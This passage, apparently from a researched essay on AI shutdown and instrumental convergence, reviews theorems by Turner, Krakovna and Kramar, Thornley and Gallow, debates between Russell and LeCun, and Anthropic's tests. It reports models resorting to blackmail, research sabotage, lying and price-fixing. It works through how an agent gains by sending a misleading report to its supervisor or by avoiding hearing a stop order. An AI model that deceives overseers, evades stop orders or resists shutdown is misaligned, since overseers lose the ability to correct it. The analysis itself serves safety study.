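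$$D = V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $V=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily provide. The minimum reaches terabytes for every fallback only if $\varepsilon$ is extremely small. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among the strange worlds that an arbitrary objective would favour, and nobody has measured that.

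The theorem also rests on four assumptions:

1. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The agent then knows the environment and finds the best possible plan for that objective.
3. Which results the agent can achieve has no bearing on which results are good.
4. The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

The fourth is the hardest to accept, because anyone who learns that people hated one ten-day blackout has learned something about every ten-day blackout. A second theorem therefore covers an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum would stay very large, because outcomes in the same group are likely to be about equally hard to achieve. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

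The disagreement over their result will probably be settled by how accurately a reward model trained on ordinary cases scores unfamiliar outcomes. If it scores them well, the designer needs much less information than the theorem suggests. But if its scores become arbitrary as outcomes become stranger, a capable agent will find outcomes that it scores wrongly. Gans's answer C is a small example of such an outcome.

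Designers can usually correct an objective once they have seen how it fails. The owners of the grid could forbid changes to the thresholds and lock the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept this, and stress that no particular bad outcome is inevitable. But they worry that a sufficiently capable agent could fail in more ways than anyone can list beforehand, and that the first failure might be too serious to learn from.

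They also leave open whether the result applies to a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training. Such a model does not explicitly maximise anything while people use it, though it might behave as if it did.

### When a flawed measure does little harm

The same mathematics gives designers several ways to use a flawed measure safely, and the simplest is to optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues prove a third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It says that no matter how little information about people's preferences the designer can convey, some objective, optimised to some limited level, does better than an agent with no information, provided that some of the best uninformed plans can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level. In Gans's example the best level was four draws, which nobody could have worked out from the scores alone.

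A cap on the score can work better than a limit on the number of draws. Suppose the model accepts the first answer that scores at least 0.6. Answers A and C both pass. Since A is far more common, the model gives it 96% of the time, and expected quality is 0.88, higher than for any number of draws in the table. A cap of 0.63 is too high, because only C passes and the model would keep drawing until it found this worst answer.

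The cap also works because the model draws answers at their usual rates. A planner searching directly for any answer above 0.6 might choose C, since the cap gives it no reason to prefer A. An agent that tries to make certain it has reached its target may keep acting long after it probably has, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

Developers of language models more often use a penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the model maximises

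$$\text{expected score} - \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the three answers, a strong penalty with $\beta=1$ leaves the model almost unchanged, at a quality of 0.75. With $\beta=0.05$, quality rises to 0.86, because the model gives answer A about nine times in ten. With $\beta=0.005$, it falls to 0.55.

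The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is for the reference model, regardless of the harm it might do. If the reference model already gives a harmful answer one time in fifty, the trained model can adopt that answer and incur only a modest penalty. The method is therefore most reliable when the familiar behaviour is safe and the dangerous behaviour is extremely rare. It works less well for an agent that routinely edits settings, because an edit that disables a safety system may look much like the others.

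Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting the agent's effect on the world instead. In their model, if the recommender must leave diversity and well-being unchanged, and its objective weighs revenue and engagement as the designers do, any gain in its score is a real gain. But it is hard to protect things that nobody has thought to list. An agent that must not change anything is useless, and one that may change only what its designers mention can't do much when most actions have side effects.

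All of these methods limit what a more capable system could achieve. An agent that stays close to familiar behaviour might satisfy a grid operator by reducing outages by 10%, but it would be less useful to someone seeking a cure for a disease that has defeated every known approach. Marklund and colleagues regard it as an open problem to reduce the risk without losing the capability, and suggest that agents could keep learning what people want as they work.

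### When people can correct the measure

Designers can also revise a flawed objective as they watch its effects. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this can lead to steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The two researchers add that the robot must not hinder people's attempts to adjust its objective.

A system that maximises the present objective may have a reason to do that. Suppose the warehouse agent has a scheme that would ship 1,000 extra parcels, and its supervisor has a 20% chance of noticing the harm and stopping the scheme. The expected loss is 200 parcels. A misleading report would take as much effort as shipping 5 parcels, but it would halve the chance that she intervenes and so reduce the expected loss by 100 parcels. To maximise parcels shipped, the agent should send the report.

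Clark (2026) develops this argument in *The Veto Variable*. As with the off switch, any chance that people will override the system's goal reduces how much of that goal the system can expect to achieve. The system could lower that chance by complying, by making itself indispensable, by influencing the overseers or by removing them. Which of these it would choose depends on how much each would itself set back the goal.

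Clark's argument works only if the system treats its goal as settled and so expects overseers to contribute nothing useful. An agent that expects overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them informed. So does an agent that is unsure what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game.

The misleading report is also worthwhile only if the agent is unlikely to be caught. If discovery would certainly end the scheme, the chance of discovery must be no more than about 11%. Clark accepts that knowing the direction of such an incentive but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

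None of the theorems above establishes that the easiest way to get a high score may be to influence the people who set or enforce it, so that claim is an inference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns a robot whose objective nobody can change, and Marklund and colleagues do not model overseers whom the agent could deceive. The inference requires that the overseers can be influenced, that the agent knows how, and that influencing them is easier than finding an honest way to raise the score. These assumptions are plausible for some capable systems in some settings, but each could be false.

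Clark also argues that a better measure of welfare would remove only part of the problem. A system that counts smiles could do without people if it found something else that registered as a smile. If its goal instead required people to exist and flourish, it would have no reason to kill them all, but it might still deceive the few people who oversee it.

To see why, suppose ten overseers look after a system that serves a million people, and each person's welfare counts for 1. Even if deceiving the overseers reduced their welfare to zero, the total would fall by only 10. If they would otherwise block a plan that adds 100, deceiving them still raises the total by 90. Clark notes that the result changes if living under an unaccountable power is itself bad for everyone it governs. A loss of 0.1% for each of the million people would total 1,000, ten times the plan's gain.

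## The view that machines will not seek survival unless built to

Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who both debated Russell about the coffee robot, argue in their *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, without specifying what the goal is. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that instinct into even the simplest nervous systems, and intelligence evolved because it helped them do so. AI systems have no such history, so Zador and LeCun expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

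Zador and LeCun support this view with examples of intelligent animals that don't seek power. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans are largely solitary. Male elephants and orangutans do fight, but over females, which suggests to them that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. However, these examples don't show that intelligent animals can lack a drive to survive, since an orangutan that doesn't seek dominance will still flee from a tiger.

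The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made the same distinction in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he adds that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept all of this, because the coffee robot in their example protects itself without any built-in instinct. Russell made this point in a public argument on Facebook prompted by Zador and LeCun's article.

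In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. As evidence, he said that orangutans don't try to dominate. But orangutans forage alone and may have little to gain from dominating others, so they would also behave this way if they were weighing costs and benefits.

Di Paolo, the cognitive scientist who doubted that anyone would want an autonomous robot, rejects survival as a subgoal. He told Quanta Magazine that a system cares about its survival only if its parts can fail and depend on one another and on their surroundings, as in a living body. A chatbot's words don't affect whether the model behind it continues to exist. His may be a good account of caring, but a delivery robot can steer around a truck without caring in that sense.

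### Goals with conditions

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills crew members after learning that they plan to disconnect it. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay for Human Progress, argues that designers don't need to build anything like HAL. An animal pursues survival in almost every situation, but a chess program's goal lasts for one game or even one move, and no chess engine resists being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate.

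A chess engine also has no information about its power supply, which might be why it doesn't resist being unplugged, rather than its limited goal. The essay's proposal for more capable systems is therefore more important than the example. It recommends that designers give these systems goals that apply only while they are running and remain subject to further instructions.

Suppose a robot's goal is "fetch coffee unless told to stop." Stopping when told to is one of the two ways to achieve this goal, so the robot has no reason to prevent its owner from giving the order.

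The writer also suggests a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown. This sounds similar but can work differently. If the robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee and its owner tells it to stop on 10% of trips, it could take a route out of her earshot. That guarantees delivery but loses the robot 0.02 points because the coffee cools.

| Goal | Expected score within earshot | Expected score out of earshot |
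|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fetch coffee, with a score of zero for resisting an order to stop | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fetch coffee unless told to stop, with 1 point for stopping when told | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The clause about resistance doesn't change the robot's choice, because a robot can't resist an order it never hears. The conditional goal removes the robot's reason to avoid hearing the order.

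The designer still has to choose carefully how many points the robot gets for stopping. If the robot spills one cup in five, a delivery attempt earns 0.8 points on average and being told to stop earns 1, so the robot would gain by alarming its owner until she stopped it. Lowering the score for stopping to 0.8 removes that incentive and makes the robot indifferent to being stopped, as the writer recommends.

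But indifference can also cause trouble. If its microphone breaks, the robot expects 0.8 points whether or not it can hear its owner, so it has no reason to repair the microphone, even though it would obey any order it heard.

### Learning the condition

Writing a condition into a goal does not ensure that a trained system learns it, because goal misgeneralisation can affect the condition too. If every order to stop during training came from someone standing in the kitchen, the robot might ignore an order its owner called from upstairs.

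Anthropic has found that training a model on examples very similar to a test may not be enough to stop it from misbehaving in that test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which a model could protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do such things in closely matched situations, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

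The rate fell to about 3% when the responses in the training examples also discussed the assistant's values and ethics. Conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. This suggests that a model learns a rule more reliably from the reasons for it than from examples of obedience alone.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to it up to 96% of the time. This is good evidence that training can suppress a particular self-protective behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models have learned a general rule. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic says its audits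 cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

The HAL essay gives another reason for optimism, which is that people control which systems survive. An earlier paper by the same writer and Simon Friedrich compared AI development to the domestication of animals, since developers keep and copy cooperative, obedient systems. But developers can select only for the obedience they observe, so they would also keep a model that behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere.

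### Whether people would leave out the safeguards

LeCun's main reply to Russell in 2019 was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would cause deaths, which is true but gives no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

Russell replied that people build such systems all the time. He said the standard approach to AI assumes a fixed, known objective, and his examples included social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of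 the kind every technology needs, like the changes made after early jetliners lost their wings.

The example supports both of them. Facebook's engineers chose a poor objective and were able to replace it. But their recommender could not foresee or hinder the replacement, so their success doesn't show that a system with those abilities would be as easy to correct.

By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought the participants might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they differed over how likely people were to accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a badly designed objective that nobody could change.

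LeCun proposed that, if safeguards failed, a second machine designed only to neutralise the first could be used. He claimed that it would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated the exchange, took Russell's objection to be that armed defenders could also have flawed objectives. LeCun replied that they would act as police with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Designers would again need to be able to specify that limit as an objective and make it reliable.

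LeCun also argued that the problem was a long way off, because AI systems in 2019 learned in advance and then carried out tasks without regard to their objective. He knew of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. That part of his argument is now dated, as Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, conspired with other sellers to fix prices and lied during negotiations. Although this was only a simulation, the model found strategies that its instructions had not spelled out.

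Pinker's argument about safeguards also depends partly on the pace of development. He expected engineers to make AI safe with the same common sense they apply to table saws, and he thought slow progress would give them plenty of time to learn from each stage. In 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-like abilities. Several large companies now pursue it openly.

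In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker considers an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting, because they require a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what people meant. He regards balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence.

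His distinction between thinking and wanting creates a difficulty here, because an intelligent system could know that nobody wanted the town flooded, but that knowledge alone would give it no reason to protect the town. Its designers have to make it act on what people mean. Language models usually interpret requests sensibly, which shows that training can achieve this to a considerable extent.

### Self-preservation as imitation

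Some language models have appeared to protect themselves even though nobody deliberately gave them that goal. In Anthropic's best-known test, Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. The HAL essay argues that the model was continuing a story. The emails supplied a secret, a deadline and colleagues mourning the agent's fate, which all pointed to blackmail as the next event in the plot.

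Quanta Magazine compares chatbots to improvisers, who accept whatever scene their partners set up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a human to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied that it had a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track. Visual impairment is a common reason for needing help with such puzzles, so a character in that position would be likely to mention it.

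Marks and colleagues give the most developed version of this account in their persona selection model. Its central prediction is that training a model to give a certain response will make it more like the sort of character who would give it. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that the prompts had not requested, some began to express a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code, because a helpful assistant would write insecure code on request.

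If the model is right, stories about AI should also affect how an AI behaves. Marks and colleagues mention HAL and the Terminator as bad role models. They also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of malicious AI to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

Kutasov and colleagues found further support in a research-sabotage test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. An AI that chose sabotage by calculating how it would serve its goal should have the same reason to do it under any name. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although none of the stories concerned blackmail. When the researchers combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, blackmail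 fell from 65% to 19%.

These results suggest that Claude's behaviour depended on how it expected an AI to act, and the researchers think it probably got those expectations from science fiction. The success of stories about good conduct in improving its behaviour doesn't prove that explanation, because such stories could help regardless of what caused the bad conduct.

Another explanation is that the behaviour came from training models to finish tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses a suggestion by researchers at Palisade that models may learn to work around obstacles, including instructions, because training on mathematics and coding often rewards only the correct final answer. Kutasov and colleagues think such training was not the main cause in Claude, because misbehaviour did not increase during reinforcement learning in their experiments. It could matter more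 in other companies' models.

Imitation may also explain less as training changes. Through reinforcement learning, randomly initialised networks have learned to play chess and Go at an expert level without human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that training language models much more heavily after pre-training will create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character.

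### Built in by accident

The claim that machines won't seek survival unless built to is less reassuring if people can build them that way by accident. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on single answers that treated continued operation as valuable. One answer to "Are you alive?" said that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. In longer conversations, these models argued against being shut down. One that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation argued for its survival but did not refuse to shut down or deceive anyone.

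Those researchers intended to produce a survival motive. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) mentions a study in which researchers trained models to claim consciousness and found that the models also expressed preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. A developer who only wanted a chatbot with a more convincing personality might produce the same preferences.

An AI that imitates a motive can also do as much harm as one that really has it. If an agent with access to a company's email sends a blackmail threat, the victim is harmed just as much even if the agent was playing a character. The HAL essay accepts this and advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who rejects the argument from instrumental convergence, told Quanta Magazine that role-playing systems with such access could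 have catastrophic effects.

The difference matters more for prevention, because changing the stories in the training text should help against imitation but would do little to an agent that had calculated it could not finish its work once switched off. Imitation could also lead to harm that has nothing to do with finishing a task. Marks and colleagues warn that if a model represents its Assistant character as mistreated, the character might resent its developer and sabotage its work.

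### What would count against each side

Marks and colleagues would see evidence against their account if AI assistants behaved in ways extremely different from any person or fictional character in the training text. Simple blackmail cannot provide that evidence because it is common in fiction. A stronger test would vary what the model stands to lose while keeping the story the same. If the model resisted more when it had more to lose, even in undramatic settings, imitation would become a less plausible explanation.

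Existing experiments don't settle whether machines will seek survival without being built to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds weak evidence for it in both. The models may instead have been role-playing or following instructions. Both studies made the threat to the model very prominent, and neither tested for subtler behaviour such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

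The HAL essay concedes that AIs would probably resist being switched off if they competed and reproduced without human supervision, and suggests banning self-replicating AIs for that reason. Resistance from such AIs would therefore be consistent with the essay's argument. Evidence against the argument would be an AI with no such history that consistently resisted shutdown across many contexts, even though its goal included accepting shutdown.

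Russell's argument would be weakened if a capable agent with a fixed, open-ended goal knew it could easily prevent its own shutdown but reliably did not, even though nobody had trained it to allow shutdown. An agent with a conditional goal would not refute him, since his argument concerns fixed objectives. But if designers could make such conditions hold as systems became more capable, LeCun would be right that safeguards are easy to build in.

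Experiments cannot resolve the separate disagreement over how reliable those conditions must be. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity could be lost.

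## Whether the mathematics shows that most goals favour staying switched on

Russell's coffee robot shows that one fixed goal can give a machine a reason to stay on. The claim that almost any goal does so is about the proportion of goals, so checking it requires deciding how to count them. Since 2019, several researchers have tried to settle the question with theorems. The critics discussed below mostly accept the proofs but dispute the assumptions.

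### Counting goals

Imagine an agent at a fork. The left branch leads to shutdown, and the right branch leads to a room where the agent can choose any of three doors, A, B or C. It stays wherever it ends up. Its goal is a ranking of these four outcomes, and it heads for the one it ranks highest.

There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, and A, B and C come first in 6 each, so the agent goes left under 6 rankings and right under 18. If every ranking is equally likely, it stays on with probability

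$$\frac{18}{24} = \frac{3}{4}$$

With $n$ doors, the probability that staying on is best is $n/(n+1)$, or 99% for 99 doors. The agent doesn't need a special preference for being on. Outcome B is also less likely to be best than the other three outcomes combined. Shutdown is less likely to be best than staying on because it is the only outcome on its branch, since an agent that is off has no choices left.

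*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version using a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, that average depends only on where it settles. The paper proves that most reward functions then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, provided it could settle in at least two other states.

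"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies this result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but discarding the score. If the player goes left, a ghost catches it and the game ends, while the other directions leave thousands of futures open. Under most reward functions, the best choice is not to go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

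"Most" has a technical meaning here. It refers to most of the ways to assign a reward function's values to the possible outcomes, with each way counted equally. For example, if a reward function gives shutdown 10 points, A 6, B 3 and C 0, there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes. Of these, 18 favour staying on and 6 favour shutdown, and the split would be the same for any other four different numbers.

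This is a count of possible reward functions, and it gives a probability only if we assume all 24 are equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption may be wrong, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, and stress that their results do not prove superintelligent AI will seek power.

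The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that values only the reward from its next step compares shutdown with the room and ignores the rewards behind the doors. If the rewards are random, it is as likely to choose shutdown as the room.

Having more options doesn't always make a route more attractive, either. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of them. A traveller who is equally likely to prefer each town will take the short road two times in three, even though the long one leaves more choices open. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same proportions, in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

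The share of goals that favour staying on also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into outcomes. If the agent's objective doesn't distinguish between A, B and C, they count as one outcome, and the chance of staying on falls to one half.

Real systems are also rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to a range of other ways of making decisions. The extended result depends on whether a decision-maker is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its parameters, such as the rewards it pursues, can redirect it from one outcome to another. The argument then depends less on perfect planning, but it still relies on counting possible targets and doesn't establish which ones a developer will end up with.

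### Agents with more than one goal

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to the informal argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He observes that an agent may have several final goals. Staying on might help a warehouse agent ship parcels but conflict with another of its goals, such as respecting its supervisor's wishes. Besides showing that survival serves one goal, the argument therefore needs assumptions about the agent's other goals and how it weighs all its goals against one another.

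The theorems avoid this objection in one respect, because a reward function already combines everything the agent wants into a single number. But the objection still applies to assumptions about how likely each reward function is. In the example with three doors, only a quarter of the possible rankings put shutdown first. If developers work hard to make an agent accept shutdown when asked, the chance that it has one of those rankings could be far higher than a quarter.

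Thorstad also argues that fears of an existential catastrophe require a stronger premise, that agents would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to that catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals they might have. For example, if it left no customers, an agent could not achieve the goal of customers receiving their orders, though it might still achieve the goal of parcels leaving the building.

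### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not pick reward functions at random, because training favours the ones that produce good behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, researchers at DeepMind, ask how much this helps. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these, and that each is equally likely.

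Now the agent enters a new situation, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, while the others lead to states it can revisit repeatedly. Training did not test the rewards that the learned function gives to any of these states, so swapping those rewards among the states produces another function that fits the training equally well.

Suppose the learned function gives 5 points for shutdown, which the agent can collect only once, and 2 points for each visit to a loading bay. After discounting, the agent expects the equivalent of two visits.

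| | Shutdown | Loading bay | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Shut down |
| Rewards swapped | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Stay on |

The swap always has this effect if the expected number of visits is above one. If shutdown was the better choice before the swap, it must have had the larger reward, which the agent can now collect repeatedly by staying on. With three such places, swapping turns each function that favours shutdown into three different functions that favour staying on, so at most a quarter of the functions favour shutdown. With $n$ places, at least $n/(n+1)$ of them favour staying on.

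Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this proof and call for work to relax them. One assumption is that the agent is patient. If it needs ten steps to reach the loading bay and halves the value of reward at each step, the discounted number of visits is about 0.002, and the argument no longer works for that bay.

The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for shutting down and 2 for each visit to the bay, and can expect the equivalent of ten visits if it stays on. Staying on then loses it 20 points. After the swap, it loses 2 points by shutting down and 10 by staying on, so shutdown is still better. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if a designer subtracts points for running time, as one might do to make an agent stop after finishing its paperclips.

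Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all compatible reward functions are equally likely. Suppose you come across someone's unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. You will almost certainly walk away, because you have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. If this assumption held for you, the chance of your walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each additional option.

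Thorstad argues that trained AI systems also generalise from what they have learned. A model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to stop when asked may also do so in new situations. This is a strong objection to the assumption, because language models would be useless if their goals became random whenever a request was unfamiliar.

An experiment that Krakovna and Kramar cite supports Thorstad on this point, although it isn't reassuring. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. It had extended the wrong pattern from its training, but a goal chosen at random from all those compatible with that training could have sent it almost anywhere.

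An agent's response to shutdown may similarly depend on which pattern it carries over from training. An agent that learned to follow instructions would probably stop when told, while one that learned to finish its task despite obstacles might treat the order as another obstacle. In Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests, training on examples of good conduct worked much better when the examples included the reasons for it, which suggests that the response depends partly on how the agent is taught.

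### What an agent does about the button

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, instead takes an agent's preference about shutdown as given and asks how the agent will act. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

Suppose the agent values continuing to run at 10 and being off at 9. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 40% chance that someone presses it. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by trying to prevent the press, or raise it to 90% by trying to cause one.

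| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 |
| Try to prevent the press | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 |
| Try to cause the press | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

The agent tries to prevent the press, and it would do the same if being off were worth 9.99. Thornley's First Theorem generalises this to agents that needn't assign numbers to outcomes at all. An agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what happens if someone presses it will reliably try to cause this. The theorem requires six conditions:

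- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Moving probability between results that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would do later and working backwards.
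- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

The first five describe a fairly orderly decision-maker. A designer would most naturally try to break the sixth, for example by adding a penalty for touching the switch. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train an AI to be reliably averse to touching it.

According to Thornley, anyone who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone must make it violate at least one of the conditions or ensure that it has no preference about shutdown. On a first look, Thornley finds no condition for which it is clear both that a useful agent could be trained to violate it and that the violation would help. One later proposal takes the second approach, training agents to be indifferent to how long they run.

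The First Theorem doesn't establish that most agents prefer to stay on. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that an agent able to make fine enough distinctions to be useful will often prefer either staying on or being shut down. For example, if a robot is told to "fetch coffee unless told to stop", its designer could make stopping worth exactly as much as an attempted delivery. Even then, a small change in how often the robot spills the coffee would give it a preference.

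The First Theorem also leaves out what an agent must give up to interfere with the button. The Third Theorem includes this, and it implies that more patient agents will give up more now to influence the button later, much as longer jobs made disabling the switch worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Thornley finds this worrying because useful agents often need to be patient.

### Preferring to stop when asked

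Thorstad replies to Thornley with an example about his dog. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting and wants to eat it, but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat the thing, but once Thorstad has told him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes an agent's unconditional preference, whereas people who fear a catastrophe need to know what the agent would prefer after someone has asked it to shut down.

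A request can change the agent's preference by changing its beliefs, as in the off-switch game. Suppose the agent again values carrying on at 10 and being off at 9, but thinks there is a 1% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −50. Carrying on then has an expected value of 9.4, so the agent prefers it. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate of the risk to 10%, the expected value of carrying on falls to 4, and the agent prefers to be off. This agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions and still help shut itself down.

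The request can also matter in itself to an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent may see an important difference between disabling a button and disabling it after someone has asked the agent to stop, and it would then violate the sixth condition.

Both replies assume that the agent cares about the right things. An agent that counts only parcels has reason to score a disaster at −50 only if fewer parcels would leave the warehouse, and the supervisor's distress has no effect on its total. Thorstad accepts that such an agent could resist, but argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must defend the assumption that agents will care so little about people. An agent can fail to do everything people want and still heed an emphatic warning of disaster.

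His model also has the person speak before the agent acts, so it leaves out agents that act to avoid hearing an order. A dog that drops things when told may still learn to turn away so that its owner doesn't see what it has found, and the coffee robot in the previous section could take a route out of earshot. Thorstad's own definition of the shutdown problem requires agents not to prevent such requests. An agent that prefers to obey orders once they arrive might still prevent them from arriving, although one that really wanted to respect people's wishes would have a reason not to.

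### When nobody knows what the agent wants

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, considers a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He distinguishes the claim that having something would help an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many things, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

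Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. A single choice between two fixed futures, one in which the agent survives and one in which it doesn't, shows why this can happen. For every set of desires that favours the first future, another set with the two values swapped favours the second.

He does find three biases. The agent is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, and that give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), disputes the second, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

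Biases of this kind can be small. Suppose an agent has three options. Two each lead to a guaranteed outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two others. If the agent's values for all four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. Resisting shutdown will often be a bigger gamble than accepting it, so this bias could even favour accepting shutdown.

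The example with three doors relies on the bias towards having more choices, since staying on opens the room and shutdown does not. Gallow argues that surviving does not always give an agent more choices than shutting down. An agent that could choose one of three successors before shutting down might have more influence over the future than one that kept running on a sealed computer.

Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic problem that these arguments need an account of what it means for something to promote a goal. The theorems have to rely on a stipulated definition, usually that something promotes the agent's goal if it raises expected reward or utility.

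### Survival as a wider set of options

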